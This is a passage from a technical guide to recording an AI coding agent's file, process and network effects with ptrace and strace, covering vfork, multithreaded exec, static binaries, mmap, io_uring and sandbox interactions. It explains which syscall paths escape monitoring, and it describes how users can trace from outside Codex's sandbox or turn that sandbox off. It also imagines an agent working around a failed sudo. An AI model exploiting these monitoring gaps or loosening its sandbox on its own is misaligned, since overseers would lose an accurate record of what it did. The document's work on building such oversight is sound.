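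The same ordering problem appears in strace's text output, so it affects anyone who parses that output to build the process tree. In a trace of a small Go program, from an issue discussed below, a call by thread 1003957 appears two lines before the return of the `clone` that created the thread. A parser that relies on each ID appearing first as a return value would fail on that line.

### vfork: the parent waits for the child

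Most programs that fork do so only to exec another program, so copying the parent's memory mappings is largely wasted work. vfork skips the copy and runs the child in the parent's own memory. On Linux, the thread that called vfork waits in the kernel until the child execs or exits, while the parent's other threads keep running.

A vfork child shares its parent's memory but not its descriptors. The child can redirect its standard output to a file without affecting the parent, so the tracer should copy the descriptor table just as it does for a fork.

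If make uses vfork to start gcc, and the tracer has set all five options, the stops come in roughly this order:

1. make, process 4102, halts at the entry stop of `vfork`.
2. make halts again for the vfork event, and `PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG` returns 4103. Process 4103 makes its first stop at about the same time.
3. The tracer resumes both. make now waits inside the kernel.
4. Process 4103 calls `execve` and halts for its exec event.
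5. make halts for the vfork-done event, since the exec has ended its wait. This stop may come slightly before or after the one in step 4.
6. make halts at the exit stop of `vfork`, with the return value 4103.

The vfork-done event is mainly useful to debuggers, which must be careful what they change while two processes share memory. An effect log doesn't need it, because the vfork event in step 2 already supplies the child's ID.

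#### How a tracer can deadlock

A tracer can easily go wrong at step 3. Suppose it resumes make and then calls `waitpid` for make alone:

- The tracer waits for make to stop.
- make waits for process 4103 to exec or exit.
- Process 4103 waits at its first stop for the tracer to resume it.

None of them can proceed, so the command hangs. The same tracer would get a little further with an ordinary fork, because the parent keeps running until it waits for the child. A test that uses only fork may therefore not reveal the bug.

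The tracer can avoid this deadlock by waiting for any tracee with `waitpid(-1, &status, __WALL)`. The `__WALL` flag includes children whose exit signal is not SIGCHLD, such as threads. The tracer can also hold an unknown child until the parent's vfork event arrives without causing the deadlock, because that event comes before the parent begins to wait, but holding the child until the vfork-done event would cause it.

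#### What a vfork looks like in the log

The parent's call stays open while the child works, so strace splits it into two lines:

```
[pid 4102] vfork( <unfinished ...>
[pid 4103] execve("/usr/bin/gcc", ["gcc", "-o", "run_tests", "tests.c"], ...) = 0
[pid 4102] <... vfork resumed>) = 4103
```

The word `unfinished` doesn't indicate an error here. If the child tries several directories before it finds gcc, all the failed `execve` lines appear between the two halves of the `vfork` line. With the `-z` option, strace prints only successful calls, so it has to wait for each call's result before printing it. The child's `execve` may therefore appear above the `vfork` that created the child.

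#### posix_spawn, and which tools use vfork

Many programs use vfork through `posix_spawn`, which creates a process and starts a program in it. `posix_spawn` is a library function, not a system call, so its name never appears in a trace. Since version 2.24, the GNU C library has implemented it with a `clone` call whose flags include `CLONE_VM` (share memory) and `CLONE_VFORK`. The tracer gets a vfork event, but the log contains `clone` or its newer version, `clone3`.

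`posix_spawn` can also open and close files in the child before the exec, while the child is still running the parent's program. If a build tool uses this feature to send output to a log file, the file's creation should be attributed to the build tool.

All three of the tools that an agent's build or test command is most likely to involve now create processes in this way on Linux:

- GNU make has used `posix_spawn` where the system provides it since version 4.3, unless whoever built make turned that off.
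- Python's `subprocess` module has used `vfork` since Python 3.10 when it considers this safe. It falls back on `fork` if, for example, the caller supplies a `preexec_fn` (a function to run in the child before the exec) or changes the child's user ID.
- Go's `os/exec` package has called `clone` with `CLONE_VFORK` and `CLONE_VM` since Go 1.9 on x86-64.

Running `strace -f -e trace=%process make test` shows whether a particular installation uses vfork, which appears in the output as `vfork` or `CLONE_VFORK`. The `%process` class limits the output to calls that create, replace or end processes. Vfork is the normal case, so a tracer that sets only `PTRACE_O_TRACEFORK` could follow the shell to make and then lose every process that make starts.

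### Exec from a thread that is not the leader

The first thread of a process is its leader, and its thread ID is the same as the process ID. Any thread may call `execve`, but only one thread survives, and it always ends up with the leader's ID.

Take process 5000, which has the threads 5000, 5001 and 5002, and suppose that 5002 calls `execve`:

1. The tracer gets an entry stop from 5002 and saves the program's path under that number.
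2. The kernel ends the other threads. Thread 5001 reports an exit with code 0, as if it had finished normally. The leader reports no exit.
3. The kernel changes the calling thread's ID from 5002 to 5000.
4. An exec event arrives from 5000. `PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG` returns the old ID, 5002.
5. The exit stop of `execve` arrives from 5000, with the result 0.

The ID 5002 never appears again, and the tracer gets no exit report for it. If the leader had already stopped at an exit event, it seems to start running again.

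The simple loop in the previous section would make two mistakes here. It keeps the arguments of each unfinished call in `pending[tid]`, so at step 5 it would look up `pending[5000]`, find whatever call the old leader had been making, such as `pause`, and log that call with the result 0 instead of the exec. It would also still count 5002 as a live tracee after the whole command had ended.

To avoid both, the tracer should move the saved call at the exec event and delete the old records:

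```
on an exec event from tid:
    old = PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG(tid)
    if old != tid:
        pending[tid] = pending[old]
        forget old
    forget every other thread of process tid
    tasks[tid].programs.append(path in pending[tid])
```

strace once had the second of these faults. The patch *Fix handling of test/threaded_execve.c testcase* explains that strace was "leaking" a thread, 18466, which it believed was still running after an exec. With the patch, the log contains the line `18460 +++ superseded by execve in pid 18466 +++`, where 18460 is the leader. A test program by Levin (2019), in *maybe_switch_current_tcp.c*, expects a further message, `<pid changed to ...>`, on the line of the `execve` call itself.

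A parser has to handle these messages, and so does anyone who uses `-ff`, which writes a separate file for each process ID. According to the test notes in Android's *threaded execve*, the output after such an exec should go into the leader's file, so the call begins in one file and the new program continues in another. The bug report *Panic when tracee calls execve outside of main thread* describes a crash in the same situation in Reverie, a framework for writing tracers.

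The tracer can also delay the exec. In step 2, the kernel waits until the tracer has collected the exit status of every other thread except the leader. If the tracer set the option that stops threads as they exit, it has to resume each of them first. A tracer that waited only for thread 5002 at this point would hang, for much the same reason as with vfork.

Another problem arises when a tracer resumes several threads one after another. Suppose it resumes thread 5002, which immediately execs and takes over the number 5000 from the old leader. The tracer's next request, meant for the old leader, goes to 5000 and resumes the new program from its exec event, which the tracer never received. The kernel patch *ptrace: make ptrace() fail if the tracee changed its pid unexpectedly*, proposed in December 2020, makes such a request fail until the tracer has collected the exec event. Eric Biederman,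 a kernel developer who reviewed the patch, did not expect the problem to be common but thought it painful to handle. Linux adopted the change in 2021.

None of this affects a multithreaded program that starts its children through fork, vfork or `posix_spawn`, because the new process has only one thread, which is the leader and keeps its ID. Only programs that replace themselves have the problem, such as a launcher that sets up an environment and then execs the real tool.

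#### Two threads that call execve at once

*ptrace(2)* has an example in which two threads of one process call `execve` at almost the same time, one for `/bin/foo` and the other for `/bin/bar`. With invented IDs, the log would read:

```
5001 execve("/bin/foo", ["foo"], ...) <unfinished ...>
5002 execve("/bin/bar", ["bar"], ...) <unfinished ...>
5000 <... execve resumed>) = 0
```

One of the calls succeeded, and the kernel ended the other thread before its call could return. The log does not show which call succeeded, because the result appears under the leader's ID. An effect log based on a guess could record the wrong program and attribute to it all the file changes made by the program that actually ran.

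The tracer can find out which program the process is now running by calling `PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG` at the exec event. If the call returns 5002, the program is `/bin/bar`. According to the manual page, this has worked since Linux 3.0. Debian distributes an older set of ptrace notes with strace's source code. Those notes describe version 3.0.0 and still say that there is no way to find out.

### The Go program that hung under strace

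In June 2023, a user reported in the Go project's bug tracker that `strace -f` hung on a very small program (bkatkam123, 2023, *syscall*). The program called `syscall.Exec` to replace itself with `ls -ld`. Go's runtime creates several threads even for a program this small, so the exec takes place in a multithreaded process.

Nobody found the cause. The reporter used strace 4.24 on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.8, with a 3.10 kernel, and saw the hang with both Go 1.17 and Go 1.20. Ian Lance Taylor, a Go developer, ran the same program without trouble under strace 5.5 on Ubuntu 20.04 and said it was hard to see how Go could be at fault. Another contributor, seankhliao, could not reproduce the hang on Fedora 27 with strace 4.24 and the same two versions of Go. The strace version alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but the old kernel or something else about the reporter's machine may be.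 The issue was still open in April 2025, labeled as needing investigation.

In Taylor's trace of a successful run, the leader, 1003953, calls `execve`. Five other threads then end, each with a question mark as the result of its last call and an exit code of 0, before the leader's `execve` returns 0. A tracer that failed to collect one of those five exits would hang at this point, but nothing in the issue shows that this happened on the reporter's machine. Go can move running code between threads, so the same program may exec from the leader in one run and from a different thread in the next. A single successful trace of a Go launcher is therefore weak evidence that a tracer handles both cases.

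## Static binaries and the effects a system call trace misses

ptrace is not the only way to record which files a command opens. Many tools intercept calls to the C library instead, a method called library interposition. It is faster, because it needs no stops, but it misses some programs entirely. ptrace catches those programs, though some effects never pass through a system call that a tracer can read.

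### How LD_PRELOAD works

Most Linux programs are dynamically linked, so they don't contain the code of library functions such as `open`. When such a program starts, the dynamic linker loads the shared libraries it needs and connects each function call to a library function of the same name. According to Linux man-pages' *ld.so(8)*, the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` lists extra libraries to load before all others. ADMIN Magazine's *Hidden Treasures* (2022) explains that if two libraries provide `open`, the linker uses the first match. A preloaded `open` therefore replaces the one in the C library.

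The substitute usually records its arguments, calls the real `open` and returns the result, but it can also block the call. Gentoo's *Sandbox*, which keeps package builds from modifying files outside their build directory, checks the arguments of each function it wraps. If the access is not permitted, it logs the attempt and returns an error.

An interposition library has to wrap every function that can have the effect it monitors. A C program can create a file with `open`, `openat`, `creat` or `fopen`, among others. Wrapping `open` doesn't cover `fopen`, because the GNU C library's `fopen` reaches the kernel through an internal function rather than the public `open`.

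*Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a preloaded library misses any system call made before the linker loads it. The library also isn't loaded into a program that starts with an empty environment, because `LD_PRELOAD` is then unset. The researchers ran into this by accident when a utility in their test suite started a program that way. Some build tools clear the environment on purpose to make builds repeatable.

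### Static binaries and direct system calls

A static binary contains its own library code, so no dynamic linker runs and `LD_PRELOAD` has no effect. Gentoo notes that with preloading alone, static programs run normally but unmonitored.

A dynamically linked program can also bypass the C library by executing the processor's system call instruction itself. Go programs are the common case. The Go toolchain normally produces a static binary unless the program depends on C code. Even a Go program that loads the C library, perhaps to look up host names, writes its files without calling it, because Go's standard library on Linux makes its own system calls for file operations.

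Languages other than Go are also affected. The crashtestdev blog post *hooking syscalls without a kernel driver* lists Go, Rust and anything that uses musl, a small C library. That list is too broad, because Rust programs for ordinary Linux distributions load the C library dynamically by default, and programs that use musl can too. The Tor Project's *Introducing oniux* adds Zig programs in its discussion of torsocks, a preload tool that sends a program's network traffic through the Tor anonymity network. If a program doesn't make its calls through a dynamically linked C library, its traffic can leak outside Tor. Debian's torsocks manual likewise excludes programs that make system calls directly.

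ptrace catches both kinds of program because the kernel imposes the stops, whichever code executed the instruction. Suppose a C program and a Go program each write the text `ok` and a newline to `out.txt`. The C program is dynamically linked and the Go program is static.

| | C program | Go program |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the source | `open` and `write` | `os.WriteFile` |
| Code that enters the kernel | the shared C library | Go code inside the program's own file |
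| Recorded by a preloaded library | the open and the write | nothing |
| `openat` in the trace | `openat(AT_FDCWD, "out.txt", O_WRONLY\|O_CREAT\|O_TRUNC, 0644) = 3` | the same, plus the flag `O_CLOEXEC` |
| `write` in the trace | `write(3, "ok\n", 3) = 3` | `write(3, "ok\n", 3) = 3` |

The rest of the two traces would look quite different. The C program's trace begins with the dynamic linker opening and mapping shared libraries, which *strace(1)* warns can produce a lot of output. The Go program's trace doesn't include this, but it does include the Go runtime's calls to set up memory and threads. Go can also move the code that writes the file to another thread, so a trace without `-f` might not contain the write.

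Some tools combine preloading with ptrace. Gentoo preloads its library into dynamically linked programs and runs static ones under ptrace. In the opening comment of the ptrace code, Gentoo (2009) calls this support limited. libiotrace, a tool for studying file access in scientific programs, uses both methods at once. According to ADMIN Magazine, its tracer checks the tracee's call stack (the list of functions in progress) at each exit stop. If none of those functions belongs to libiotrace, the preloaded library has missed the call, and the tracer passes the details on for recording.

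K23, a tool by Gómez Moreno and colleagues, uses ptrace only at startup. It traces a program from its first instruction, makes sure that the preloaded library is present, and detaches once the library has loaded. After that, the program avoids ptrace's context switches. For an effect log, ptrace alone is simpler and treats all these programs alike, except children created with `CLONE_UNTRACED`.

### Writes through a memory-mapped file

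`mmap` can make a file's contents appear as a range of a process's memory. The program then reads and changes the file with ordinary processor instructions. These are not system calls, so ptrace doesn't stop for them. A trace of a program that modifies `state.bin` this way might contain only this:

```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "state.bin", O_RDWR) = 3
mmap(NULL, 4096, PROT_READ|PROT_WRITE, MAP_SHARED, 3, 0) = 0x7f3a5c000000
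close(3) = 0
```

The mapping remains valid after the `close`, so the program can change the file at any time until it removes the mapping or exits. The trace shows which file the program mapped and whether it could write to that file, but not whether or when it did.

The `mmap` calls that can change a file are those with the `MAP_SHARED` flag, which carries changes in memory through to the file, according to Linux man-pages' *mmap(2)*. With `MAP_PRIVATE`, changes stay in the process. The dynamic linker maps shared libraries with `MAP_PRIVATE`, so most `mmap` lines in a typical trace have no effect on any file.

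A later `msync` call suggests that the program wrote to a mapped file. Linux man-pages' *msync(2)* describes the call as flushing changes in a mapped file back to the file system. Its arguments are an address and a length, so the tracer has to match them to an earlier `mmap` to find the file. Programs often don't call `msync`, because the kernel tracks changed pages and writes them to storage itself.

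Go's linker writes its output through a memory mapping. A trace of `go build` shows the linker creating and mapping the executable, but it may show no `write` calls for most of the contents. The log still lists the new file because it includes the `openat` call that created it. A change to a file that existed before the command is easier to miss, because the only sign of it may be a mapping, which the program might have used only for reading.

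An effect log should therefore mark a file as possibly modified whenever a process maps it with `MAP_SHARED` through a descriptor open for reading and writing. Comparing the file's contents before and after the command would show whether it changed. A file watcher based on inotify, the Linux interface that reports changes to files, would miss writes made through the mapping. The inotify manual in Linux man-pages lists `mmap`, `msync` and `munmap` (which removes a mapping) as causing no events, and Heinrich Schuchardt ran a test to confirm this for `munmap`.

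### Calls that the vDSO answers

Programs read the time so often that entering the kernel for each request would be wasteful. The kernel therefore maps a small library, the vDSO (virtual dynamic shared object), into every process and keeps the necessary data in memory that the process can read, so a program can get the time with an ordinary function call. These calls do not appear in strace's output and are invisible to seccomp filters, according to the Linux man page *vdso(7)*.

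On x86-64, the vDSO manual page lists four functions: `clock_gettime`, `gettimeofday`, `time` and `getcpu`, which returns the processor the thread is running on. Linux 6.11 added a fifth that supplies random numbers. None of them changes a file, starts a program or opens a connection, so an effect log doesn't need to record calls to them. The log should take its timestamps from the tracer's clock anyway.

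The gap can still confuse someone comparing traces from two machines, because the vDSO makes the real system call when it can't supply an answer, for example when a virtual machine has an unsuitable clock. The same test suite may then produce thousands of `clock_gettime` lines on one machine and none on the other. K23 disables the vDSO to make all these calls visible. This is useful for a tool that must intercept everything, but it would only add stops to a trace of file changes.

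### Requests submitted through io_uring

io_uring, available since Linux 5.1, lets a program submit input and output requests in batches. The program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program places requests in the submission queue, and the kernel carries them out and places the results in the completion queue. A request can open, write, rename or delete a file, or connect a socket.

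None of these requests causes the stops that the equivalent system call would. A trace might show only the following:

```
io_uring_setup(8, {flags=0, ...}) = 4
io_uring_enter(4, 2, 2, IORING_ENTER_GETEVENTS, NULL, 8) = 2
```

The program created a pair of queues, submitted two requests and waited for two results. strace doesn't print what the requests were. The return value of 2 is the number of requests the kernel accepted, so it would be the same even if both had later failed. io_uring also has a mode in which a kernel thread checks the submission queue, which makes even the `io_uring_enter` calls rare.

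io_uring leaves a larger gap in an effect log than mapped files do. The log at least contains a mapped file's name, but a deletion through io_uring can leave no name. Once `io_uring_setup` succeeds, the log should mark that process's file and network records as incomplete.

Few programs in a typical build use io_uring; compilers, linkers and `make` use ordinary system calls. libuv, Node.js's input/output library, added support for io_uring file operations in 2023, but Node.js leaves it off by default because of security concerns. Docker's default seccomp profile has blocked io_uring since version 25, and since Linux 6.6 an administrator can turn it off for a whole machine with the `kernel.io_uring_disabled` setting. `io_uring_setup` then fails, and programs that can work without io_uring fall back on ordinary system calls, which the tracer records. Turning io_uring off is the simplest way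 to get complete logs of an agent's commands.

### Reading arguments inside the kernel

Monitoring from inside the kernel can still be subject to the race in which a pathname changes after the tracer reads it. Houssel and colleagues compared several ways of using eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the kernel. eBPF programs attached to the start of a system call have the same weakness as ptrace, while those attached to Linux's security module hooks resist it better.

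The weakness affects most of the system calls that security tools watch. Houssel and colleagues counted 41 system calls in the attack signatures of Falco, a monitoring tool. Of these, 30 take a pointer to the program's memory, and in 20 of those 30 a pointer leads to a file name or file handle.

Security hooks can also catch file opens submitted through io_uring, because those opens still go through the kernel's permission checks. But the hooks don't reveal individual stores to a mapped file, and they don't correspond one to one with system calls. By default, only a privileged user can load eBPF programs. Houssel and colleagues consider ptrace the only option in a restricted environment without access to the host, even though they rate it poor for efficiency, visibility and robustness.

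### Work done by a running service

A command can also have a process outside its own tree do the work. When someone runs `docker run`, for example, the `docker` program is only a client, and the Docker daemon, a service that was already running, starts the container. A tracer that follows the client and all its descendants never reaches the container.

Suppose an agent runs the project's tests in a container that has write access to the project directory. The tests may create and delete files there, but the trace would contain none of those calls. It would contain the client's connection:

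```
connect(3, {sa_family=AF_UNIX, sun_path="/var/run/docker.sock"}, 23) = 0
```

The `write` calls that follow contain the request, which includes the image, the command and the shared directories. Docker uses unencrypted HTTP on this socket, so strace can print the request if the user raises the 32-byte limit on strings. The log still does not show what the container did, but a second tracer running inside the container would record that.

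When a test inserts a row into PostgreSQL, the server's processes write the database files, so the trace shows only socket traffic. An effect log should list each connection to a local service so a reviewer knows where to look for further effects.

If a service starts during a traced command, the effects of later commands can end up in that command's log. Gradle, a build tool for Java, leaves a daemon running to speed up later builds. If the agent's first build starts the daemon under `strace -f`, strace follows it and keeps running after the build has finished. When a second build uses the same daemon, its file changes appear in the first build's log. Running Gradle with `--no-daemon` keeps each build's file changes in its own command's log.

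Open MPI, which is used for parallel computing, also has a service of this kind, a process called `orted` that starts the processes that do the calculation. To avoid tracing `orted` itself, libiotrace has each new process send the tracer a request to attach, through a socket. This works only for programs that load or include libiotrace.

### 32-bit programs on a 64-bit kernel

A 64-bit Linux system can usually run 32-bit programs as well. An agent's build may include some, such as an old vendor tool or a test that gcc compiled with `-m32`. ptrace stops them like any others, but their system calls have different numbers. These are some that matter to an effect log on x86:

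| System call | Number in a 64-bit program | Number in a 32-bit program | Meaning of the 32-bit number in the 64-bit table |
|---|---|---|---|
| `write` | 1 | 4 | `stat` |
| `open` | 2 | 5 | `fstat` |
| `execve` | 59 | 11 | `munmap` |
| `rename` | 82 | 38 | `setitimer` |
| `openat` | 257 | 295 | `preadv` |

The `arch` field shows which system call table applies. The tracer needs a complete copy of each table. ADMIN Magazine describes generating one from the kernel's source, because no C header lists every call with its arguments. Some 32-bit programs make all their socket calls through a single call, `socketcall`, so a tracer that looks only for `connect` would miss their connections.

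strace includes these tables, but decoding the arguments depends on how someone built it. Many arguments are pointers to structures, and the layout of a structure can differ between 32-bit and 64-bit programs. `strace -V` lists the build's features. According to *strace(1)*, `m32-mpers` means that it can decode 32-bit programs properly, and `no-m32-mpers` means that it can trace them but not decode them properly. A pathname is a plain string with the same layout in both, so the names of files should still be right in such a build. File sizes, times and other values in structures may be wrong.

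Filters can also distinguish 32-bit programs from 64-bit ones. `-e trace=unlink@32` traces only `unlink` calls by 32-bit programs, while `-e trace=unlink` covers both. x86-64 has a third kind of program, x32, which uses 64-bit instructions with 32-bit pointers. Some of its system call numbers are different. For example, `readv` is 515 in an x32 program and 19 in an ordinary 64-bit program.

Interposition has more trouble with a build that mixes 32-bit and 64-bit programs, because a 32-bit program can't load a 64-bit library. The user has to install both versions of the preloaded library and put `$LIB` in its path. The dynamic linker replaces `$LIB` with `lib` or `lib64`, depending on the program. If the 32-bit version is missing, the linker prints an error and the program runs unmonitored.

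## Commands that behave differently when traced

Running a command under strace can change its outcome. A test suite may fail only when traced, and an agent that mistakes the failure for a bug in its own edit may start changing correct code.

### Setuid programs such as sudo

A setuid program normally runs with the privileges of the file's owner, which for sudo is root. When an ordinary user traces the process with strace, the kernel starts the program without those extra privileges. Otherwise the user could take over the machine, because a tracer can rewrite its tracee's memory and registers.

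sudo then exits with an error about its effective user ID. If an agent's command includes `sudo apt-get install libpq-dev`, the package doesn't get installed, and the agent may look for a way around the problem, such as compiling the library in its home directory. The effect log would then be an accurate record of work that an untraced run wouldn't have involved.

If strace runs as root, its `-u` option avoids this:

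```
sudo strace -f -u dev -E HOME=/home/dev -o trace.log make test
```

strace keeps its root privileges here, but make runs as the user `dev`, and any setuid program that make starts gets its usual privileges. `-u` sets the user and group IDs and leaves the environment alone, so the example also sets `HOME`, which sudo usually changes to root's home directory. An administrator can instead install strace itself as setuid root. *strace(1)* recommends this only if access is limited to users trusted with full root privileges, since they could then trace anyone's processes.

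A sandbox can also make sudo fail, even without a tracer. Many coding agents run commands under bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the system. bubblewrap sets the `no_new_privs` flag, which *Locked-down defences*, the documentation of one such sandbox, lists as its protection against setuid programs such as sudo. When this flag causes the failure, sudo's error message mentions the "no new privileges" flag, and removing strace makes no difference.

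### Debuggers and other tracers

A thread can have only one tracer. With `-f`, strace is already attached to every process the command starts, so if the command runs a debugger, the debugger cannot trace its own target. gdb, for example, starts the target as a child process, and the child's `PTRACE_TRACEME` call fails with `EPERM`. For the same reason, a second strace inside the command fails, and a developer cannot attach gdb to a traced test that has hung. The `TracerPid` line in `/proc/<pid>/status` shows the current tracer's ID, or 0 if there is none.

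A gdb session in a mailing list archive (Openwall, 2024) shows the messages to look for: "Could not trace the inferior process" and "ptrace: Operation not permitted". gdb had also printed a warning that it could not disable address space randomization. A container's seccomp profile can cause all three messages, but a second tracer would not cause the warning about randomization.

rr, a debugger that records a program's run so that a developer can replay it, also relies on ptrace and can't record a process that strace is tracing. It is more accommodating when it is the outer tracer, because it emulates the ptrace calls that its tracees make on one another. O'Callahan (2018), in *ASAN And LSAN Work In rr*, reported that the leak detector LeakSanitizer works under rr but not under gdb. strace has no such emulation, so tests that use a debugger need a separate, untraced run.

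### LeakSanitizer

LeakSanitizer finds memory that a program allocated and can no longer reach. C and C++ projects often use it without naming it. According to maskray.me's *All about LeakSanitizer*, compiling with `-fsanitize=address` turns it on by default on systems that support it.

To search for leaks, LeakSanitizer has to suspend the program's threads and read their registers, which may contain the only remaining pointer to a block of memory. According to a comment in GNU's `sanitizer_stoptheworld_linux_libcdep` source file, it does this by starting a helper task that attaches to every thread with ptrace. The helper can't attach if strace is already attached.

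LLVM, the compiler project that develops LeakSanitizer, has a test that checks that LeakSanitizer fails under strace. The program in LLVM's *strace test* allocates 42 bytes and keeps a pointer to them in a static variable, so it has no leak. Under strace it must still fail with a fatal error and the hint "LeakSanitizer does not work under ptrace (strace, gdb, etc)". LLVM's patch *Make lsan complain loudly when running under ptrace* added the test in October 2016.

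The leak check normally runs as the program exits, so a test program can report that every test passed and then return a failure code, which `make` treats as a failed target. Setting `ASAN_OPTIONS=detect_leaks=0` for the traced run avoids the error and keeps AddressSanitizer's other checks. A second run without strace can check for leaks.

### Parent processes and signals

Normally strace is the parent of the command it starts, so a command that calls `getppid` gets strace's process ID instead of the shell's. Most callers of the command are unaffected, because strace returns the command's exit status, or ends itself with the same signal if one killed the command.

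The `-D` option removes this difference by making strace a grandchild of the command, which stays a direct child of whatever started it. The caller then waits for the command, not strace. strace may still be writing its log when the command exits, so a program that reads the log should first wait for strace to exit.

Whether strace is the command's parent also affects how an agent enforces time limits. When strace starts a command and writes to a file with `-o`, it blocks fatal signals such as SIGTERM by default. If the agent sends SIGTERM to the process it started, the signal goes to strace and the command keeps running. If the agent then sends SIGKILL, strace dies but the traced processes continue untraced, unless the user chose `--kill-on-exit`. With `-D`, the agent's signal goes to the command itself. `-DD` also puts strace in its own process group, so it survives a signal to the command's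 whole group and can record how the command ended.

*ptrace(2)* lists a bug in which the kernel notifies the tracer, but not the process's real parent, when a traced process is suspended. A shell or test that waits for a child to stop could then hang. The manual's last confirmation of the bug is for Linux 2.6.38.6, from 2011, so current kernels may behave correctly.

strace also runs its command without a shell. A script that has no first line such as `#!/bin/sh` fails with `ENOEXEC` ("exec format error"), even though it works when a user types its name in a shell. `strace -f sh script` solves this.

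### Attaching to a running process

Attaching can cause a stray `EINTR` in `read` on an inotify descriptor as well as in `epoll_wait`. The ptrace manual lists both and says its list is probably incomplete. Suppose an agent leaves a program running that watches source files and reruns the tests after each edit. Attaching strace while the program is waiting for a change can make it exit if it treats `EINTR` as fatal, and later edits will then go untested.

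Many programs are safe because their language retries an interrupted system call automatically. Python has done this for most calls since version 3.5. Starting the watcher under strace avoids the risk.

### Timeouts and race conditions

Tracing slows programs that make many system calls, so a test that normally finishes just within its time limit may exceed it. Such tests are unreliable even without a tracer. OpenAI's *linux sandbox* (2026) records a fix for a test in its Codex agent that ran so close to its limit that it sometimes failed with exit code 124, which usually indicates a timeout. A test like that would probably fail much more often under strace.

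Commands that rely on fixed delays can also fail when traced. Suppose a test starts the server from the earlier example, waits one second and connects to port 9090. If the traced server needs two seconds to start, the trace will contain a `connect` that failed with `ECONNREFUSED`, just as it would if the agent had put the wrong port in `config.toml`. A later successful `bind` to port 9090 in the same trace would suggest that the server only started too late.

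Tracing can also hide a race condition or make a rare one common, because the stops change when each process reaches its system calls. For example, two test workers might both check that a file is missing and then both try to create it. strace handles one stop at a time, so calls that would otherwise overlap may run one after the other, and the collision may disappear. If an agent is fixing a race condition, a pass under strace is poor evidence that the fix works, and the test needs repeated runs without tracing.

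### When the kernel refuses a tracer

Sometimes strace cannot trace at all. When a tracer tries to attach to another process, the kernel makes these checks:

1. The tracer's user and group IDs must match all of the target's (real, effective and saved).
2. The target must be dumpable.
3. The two processes must be in the same user namespace (a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own set of user IDs and privileges), and the tracer must have every capability that the target has.
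4. Other security modules, such as Yama, must allow it.

The `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` capability in the target's user namespace exempts a tracer from the first three.

Yama's setting is in `/proc/sys/kernel/yama/ptrace_scope` and defaults to 1. The two stricter settings also restrict commands started under strace. Setting 2 requires `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` for tracing, and setting 3 disables tracing. An administrator can't lower the setting from 3 without restarting the machine.

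### Docker containers

strace now works in an ordinary Docker container if it starts the command itself. According to Docker's documentation, the default seccomp profile blocks ptrace only on kernels older than 4.8. On those kernels, a tracer could change a system call after the seccomp filter had approved it, and so bypass the filter. Linux 4.8 reversed the order of the two steps, and Tiigi (2018), in *seccomp*, changed Docker's profile to allow ptrace from that version on.

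Much of the advice online predates this change or describes older installations. jvns.ca's *why strace doesnt work in docker* (2020) attributes the failure to a blocked system call, even though root in the container was the same user as root on the host. On an old kernel, the narrowest fix is to start the container with `--cap-add SYS_PTRACE`. Since the change described in git.coopcloud.tech's *Align default seccomp profile with selected capabilities*, this option also makes the seccomp profile allow ptrace. `--security-opt seccomp=unconfined` also works, but it removes the whole profile.

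Two restrictions remain on new kernels. When a traced process starts a setuid program, the kernel checks for `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`, which Docker doesn't give containers by default. `strace -u` therefore needs `--cap-add SYS_PTRACE` in a container, even when root runs it. Docker's documentation also lists `process_vm_readv` as blocked, so a tracer may need to read pathnames with `PTRACE_PEEKDATA` instead.

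### Agent sandboxes

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, blocks `ptrace` in its default Linux sandbox, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes as bubblewrap plus seccomp, with network access off. In Codex's source code, the seccomp filter that restricts the network also makes `ptrace` fail with `EPERM`. The filter in docs.rs' *zerobox-linux-sandbox 0.3.3*, another project's version of later Codex code, denies `ptrace` too. An April update recorded in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) added `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev` to the denied calls.

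An agent therefore can't run a command under `strace` inside this sandbox. LeakSanitizer should also fail there and print its hint about strace and gdb, even though no tracer is attached. Running `codex sandbox linux strace true` shows whether an installed version of Codex blocks `strace`.

A user can avoid the sandbox's block on ptrace by tracing from outside the sandbox, starting Codex itself with `strace -f`. The kernel then attaches strace to each new process automatically, so the sandboxed commands never have to call ptrace. The trace also includes the agent's own system calls, which the user has to separate from the commands' calls. On systems where bubblewrap is a setuid program, it would run without its setuid privileges under an ordinary user's strace, and the sandbox might not start.

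Another option is to turn off Codex's sandbox with `--sandbox danger-full-access` and rely on a container for isolation. OpenAI suggests this for containers in which the sandbox can't run. Commands can then use strace, subject to Docker's rules. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Linux sandbox uses bubblewrap, the relay tool socat and an optional seccomp filter, and child processes inherit its restrictions. Bubblewrap doesn't block ptrace between processes in the same sandbox unless it is given a filter that does, so whether strace works there may depend on the installation. Running `strace true` as a sandboxed command shows whether it does.

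### Recognising a failure caused by tracing

The simplest way to check whether strace caused a failure is to rerun the command without it, using a fresh copy of the files because the first run may have changed them. If the command still fails, strace is probably not the cause, though the sandbox may be.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| sudo reports that its effective user ID is not 0 | An ordinary user is tracing a setuid program | Run strace as root with `-u` |
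| sudo mentions the "no new privileges" flag | The sandbox | Run the command outside the sandbox |
| gdb or strace prints "Operation not permitted" | Another tracer, Yama, or a container or sandbox filter | Check `TracerPid`, then `ptrace_scope`, then the filter |
| Tests pass, then LeakSanitizer reports a fatal error | LeakSanitizer can't use ptrace | Set `detect_leaks=0` and check for leaks in an untraced run |
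| A test times out or connects before its server is ready | Slower execution | Raise the limit, or repeat the test untraced |
| A command keeps running after SIGTERM | strace received the signal and blocked it | Use `-D`, or signal the whole process group |
| A file watcher exits when strace attaches | A stray `EINTR` | Start the watcher under strace |
| A script fails with "exec format error" | The script has no `#!` line | Run it as `strace -f sh script` |

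## What tracing costs on builds and test suites

Tracing delays a command at every system call, so the slowdown depends mainly on how often the command makes them. A program that does arithmetic for a minute may take barely longer under strace, while one that spends a minute opening small files may take several minutes. Builds fall in between, taking 1.4 to 3 times as long in most published measurements.

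### The cost of one traced call

Each traced system call causes four context switches, two at its entry stop and two at its exit stop, while an untraced call might cause none. The tracer also makes several system calls of its own at each stop, and strace formats the arguments and writes a line of output.

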